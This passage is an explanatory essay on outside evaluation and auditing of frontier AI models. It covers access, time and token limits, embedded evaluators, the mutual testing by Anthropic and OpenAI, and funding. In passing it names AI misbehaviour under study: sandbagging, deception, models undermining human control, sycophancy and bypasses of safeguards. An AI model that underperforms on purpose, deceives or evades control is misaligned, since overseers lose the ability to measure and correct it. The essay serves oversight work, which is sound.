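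Both documents come from people with a stake in the matter. The Forum represents companies that would have to give auditors access and pay for the audits, while several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, whose work is testing models. The two sides disagree more about how much access outsiders need than about whether outsiders are useful.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, doubts that anyone is ready to audit the risk of losing control of AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies don't make standardised claims about this risk that an outsider could verify, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring it. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish their evidence so that others can develop standards. This objection to auditing is strong for claims such as "the model won't resist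 human control", but weaker for a claim that a model scored 62% on a named test, because an auditor with the right access can check that today.

### Terms that can change an outside result

Outside testers often have very little time with a model before its release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that some get days instead of weeks. They may also share one connection to the model with other testers, with a limit on how much they can use it.

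The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said in 2024 that light, automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. It said that tests with manual elicitation and some expert attacks take one to two weeks, and that thorough expert attacks, or experiments on how much a model helps people carry out a task, can take several weeks. An evaluator with five days can therefore do only the light tests, which AISI considers the least accurate. OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators calls for the strongest reasonable set-up when testing what a model can do, but five days leave little time to find one.

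A cap on tokens per minute can make a test take days or weeks. Suppose an evaluator wants to run 500 agent tasks five times each, at one million tokens per attempt. With a cap of 500,000 tokens a minute, those 2.5 billion tokens take about three and a half days. If four evaluators share the cap equally, the test takes about two weeks. An evaluator who has only one week will then have to drop half the runs, use fewer tasks or give the agent fewer tokens per attempt, which could lower its score.

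The model may also change after the test. Developers often give outsiders an early checkpoint, a copy saved before training or safety work is complete. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an early "proxy" model that closely resembles the final one, but said it was an open question how to define a close enough match. Rerunning some items on the released version would help, though a small sample can reveal only large changes. With 100 items, each run once on each version, and a within-item variance of 0.10, the difference between the two versions' scores has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so a drop of five points could easily be chance.

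Evaluators also need to know which safeguards were on. If a model refuses to explain how to attack a network while its safeguards are on, evaluators can't tell whether it knows how. AISI therefore asks for two versions, the one the public will use and a "helpful-only" one that answers any request. It also wants to switch off filters outside the model, train the model further, and compare its own results with the developer's. OpenAI says it let organisations working on cybersecurity and biology test GPT-5 with and without safeguards.

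Some evaluators of GPT-5 could read the model's reasoning, which can expose sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Two evaluators could therefore get the same score and draw opposite conclusions, because only one could see why the model failed.

Evaluators need protection for their own material too. One developer told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that evaluators could ask it not to keep their data, but that this wasn't always technically possible before a release. An evaluator with a secret test may therefore have to choose between testing before release and keeping the test secret.

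Who controls publication affects what readers learn from outside evaluations. Under contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025, outside evaluators needed its written approval before publishing, and the outputs of unreleased models were confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and it had approved several. But if a developer can block a report, readers can't tell whether the published ones are typical.

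### Government testing agreements

In August 2024, the US institute that later became CAISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, it worked with AISI to test an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. AISI has its own arrangements with developers, and the two institutes have agreed to work together.

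Government institutes can use classified information about weapons and attackers and don't need developers' money, but they still depend on developers' cooperation. An institute that publishes harsh findings can't be sure of getting early access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, developers took part in outside testing voluntarily, and most of it took place under confidential contracts whose terms even regulators rarely saw.

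Joint testing by two government institutes is a good opportunity to check reproducibility, because both can have the same unreleased model at the same time. They could run a few identical tests separately before comparing results, then divide the remaining work. Dividing all the work from the start would cover more risks in the same number of days, but would not show whether the institutes get the same scores.

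### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what the company knows about its systems and what evaluators know. It also says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they assess.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the most extensive. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest tier. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest. It is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs approval to publish.

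On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of these agreements in some detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
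| Size | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Question | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts |
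| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Apollo must inform OpenAI before substantive talks with staff whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance | OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can question in public | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions; no public results on models used only inside the company |

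At OpenAI, METR will study misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and choose what to prioritise within it. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. That seems fair, because Goodfire's main readers will be OpenAI's own staff, so it will be supplying expertise more than checking claims.

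Critics say OpenAI promised more access than it gave. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objecting that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen access over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff.

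Conversations with staff matter because logs don't show which tests the company considered and dropped. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours, but it could also keep a true and important remark out of the report.

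Even evaluators with the widest access may be unable to publish their evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was allowed to say that its conclusions depended on redacted material, and it included a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

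That table is useful, but it doesn't let anyone check the judgement. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another careful evaluator might have reached a different conclusion. Developers could test this without publishing secrets by showing the same evidence to two evaluators who work separately. If the two agree, readers have more reason to trust the conclusion.

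These arrangements also do little to help readers compare companies. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but under different terms and on different questions, so its reports won't show which company's models are safer. Transluce will record its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, to help readers interpret its findings. If every embedded evaluator did the same, readers could at least see which differences in findings might come from differences in access.

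### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

In mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's released models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some safeguards outside its models that would have interrupted the other's tests. OpenAI ran most tests with the Claude models' reasoning on, and repeated some with it off.

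Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well as its own models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. Every model except o3 flattered users to some degree. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at putting a system's instructions ahead of a user's, but were less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to attempts to bypass their safeguards.

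In OpenAI's hallucination test, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes. These results are hard to compare because which models did better depends on how the scoring rule weighs refusals against mistakes.

| Result on 100 questions | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 70 | 10 |
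| Right | 20 | 50 |
| Wrong | 10 | 40 |
| Right answers, as a share of all questions | 20% | 50% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 10% | 40% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of questions answered | 33% | 44% |

The cautious model scores better on both measures of error but worse on accuracy. A developer will naturally design a test around the failures it worries about in its own models, and the scoring may suit those models better. OpenAI cautioned against exact comparisons, because each company knew its own models better and had more access to them.

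Brundage and colleagues count the exercise among several promising but early developments. Its main value was that each company got a second opinion fairly cheaply, because the tests were already built and debugged. But the two companies are competitors, so neither was as independent as an outside evaluator. Either might have written a mild report in the hope of getting one in return, and readers might have taken a harsh report for marketing.

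### What a thorough evaluation costs

Brundage and colleagues estimate that an entire AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A single test can now cost as much. ARC Prize's 12 runs of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, one for each combination of scaffold and reasoning effort, cost about $359,000 in total. Running each combination five times would have cost about $1.8 million.

Tests of agents are expensive because each attempt is long. According to UK AISI, some evaluations of leading models now require hundreds of millions of tokens. Suppose an agent uses 100 million tokens on each of 40 tasks, at an average of $2 per million. One run would cost $8,000, and ten runs would cost $80,000. Adding a second scaffold would double the cost, and so would testing a second model.

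Cutting the token budget to save money can make agents look weaker than they are, as on AISI's cyber ranges. AISI has found that this especially affects newer models. If an institute gives two models the same small budget, it may conclude that the newer one is only slightly better when the gap would be much wider at a realistic budget.

The French National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) has published advice, summarised by AISI, for evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access or expertise. INESIA advises them to start by deciding which decision the work will inform, who will make it and which results would change it. It then advises them to run light tests to see whether there is reason to look further, and to state the limitations in their report.

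Asking what decision a result will inform can save a lot of money. Suppose a government will require extra safeguards for any model that scores above 50%. If a first run gives 80% with a standard error of 3 points, more runs won't change the decision. If it gives 52% with the same standard error, repeats are worth paying for because the true score could easily be below 50%.

Starting with light tests is riskier, because a dangerous model that passes one never gets a thorough test. AISI uses a similar system, in which a worrying result in a light test leads to a more thorough one, but it isn't sure how often light tests miss a problem. Tests with small budgets underestimate newer models most, so light tests may fail on the models that matter most. An institute could limit this risk by giving a thorough test to a few models that passed the light one, which would also show how often the light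 test misses problems.

### Who should pay

Developers often pay the people who test their models. OpenAI said in 2025 that it offered all its outside assessors payment, in money or free use of its models, and that payment never depended on the results. Some declined the payment. Transluce is taking no payment for its work at OpenAI, though OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide equipment and a place to work.

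Even if a developer promises not to link payment to results, an evaluator that earns half its income from that developer knows that a damaging report could lose it the next contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that evaluators disclose their financial ties, that staff wait before moving between an auditor and a developer, and that standard contract terms stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. From AAL-2 upwards, auditors would also need income from several sources. At AAL-3, the money would have to come from someone other than the company under audit.

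A pooled fund could meet that condition. Developers would pay into it according to their revenue or computing power, and an independent board would choose the evaluators and assign them to companies. An evaluator that published an unwelcome result would have no reason to fear losing its next contract. The board could also pay two evaluators to repeat the same test, which no single developer has much reason to do. The fund would also be a good way to pay for shared work, such as repairing public tests.

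A large contributor to a voluntary fund could threaten to leave, so a compulsory fee would be more secure. In the United States, listed companies pay a compulsory fee for the board that oversees their auditors, although each company still hires and pays its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would need staff who understand AI evaluation, and such people are already scarce.

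If governments or charities pay for evaluations, evaluators don't need money from developers, but the funding may be slow to arrive or tied to the funders' own priorities. Public testing can also prevent developers from choosing their evaluator, as in NIST's blind-data programme.

None of these funding schemes would give evaluators access to unreleased models. Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI still approves its staff and decides what more they may see. An evaluator paid from a pooled fund could still be refused access. Developers' control over access may well threaten independence more than funding does, since an evaluator can look for another donor if it loses one, but only the developer can grant access to an unreleased model.

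Purchasing rules could help with both problems. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI, with stricter requirements for uses such as health and defence. Developers would then have a commercial reason to accept audits. But a badly written rule could make matters worse, because a developer that needs only a certificate will look for the cheapest and most agreeable auditor. Such a rule would also favour large companies, for which a $500,000 audit is a minor expense.

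A better rule would require a certificate and specify the evaluator's access. A health ministry could require that an accredited evaluator, not chosen by the developer, test the exact version hospitals will use and have the right to publish the scores and settings without the developer's approval. A small hospital couldn't insist on these terms by itself, but a national buyer could, and other buyers could then use the same results.
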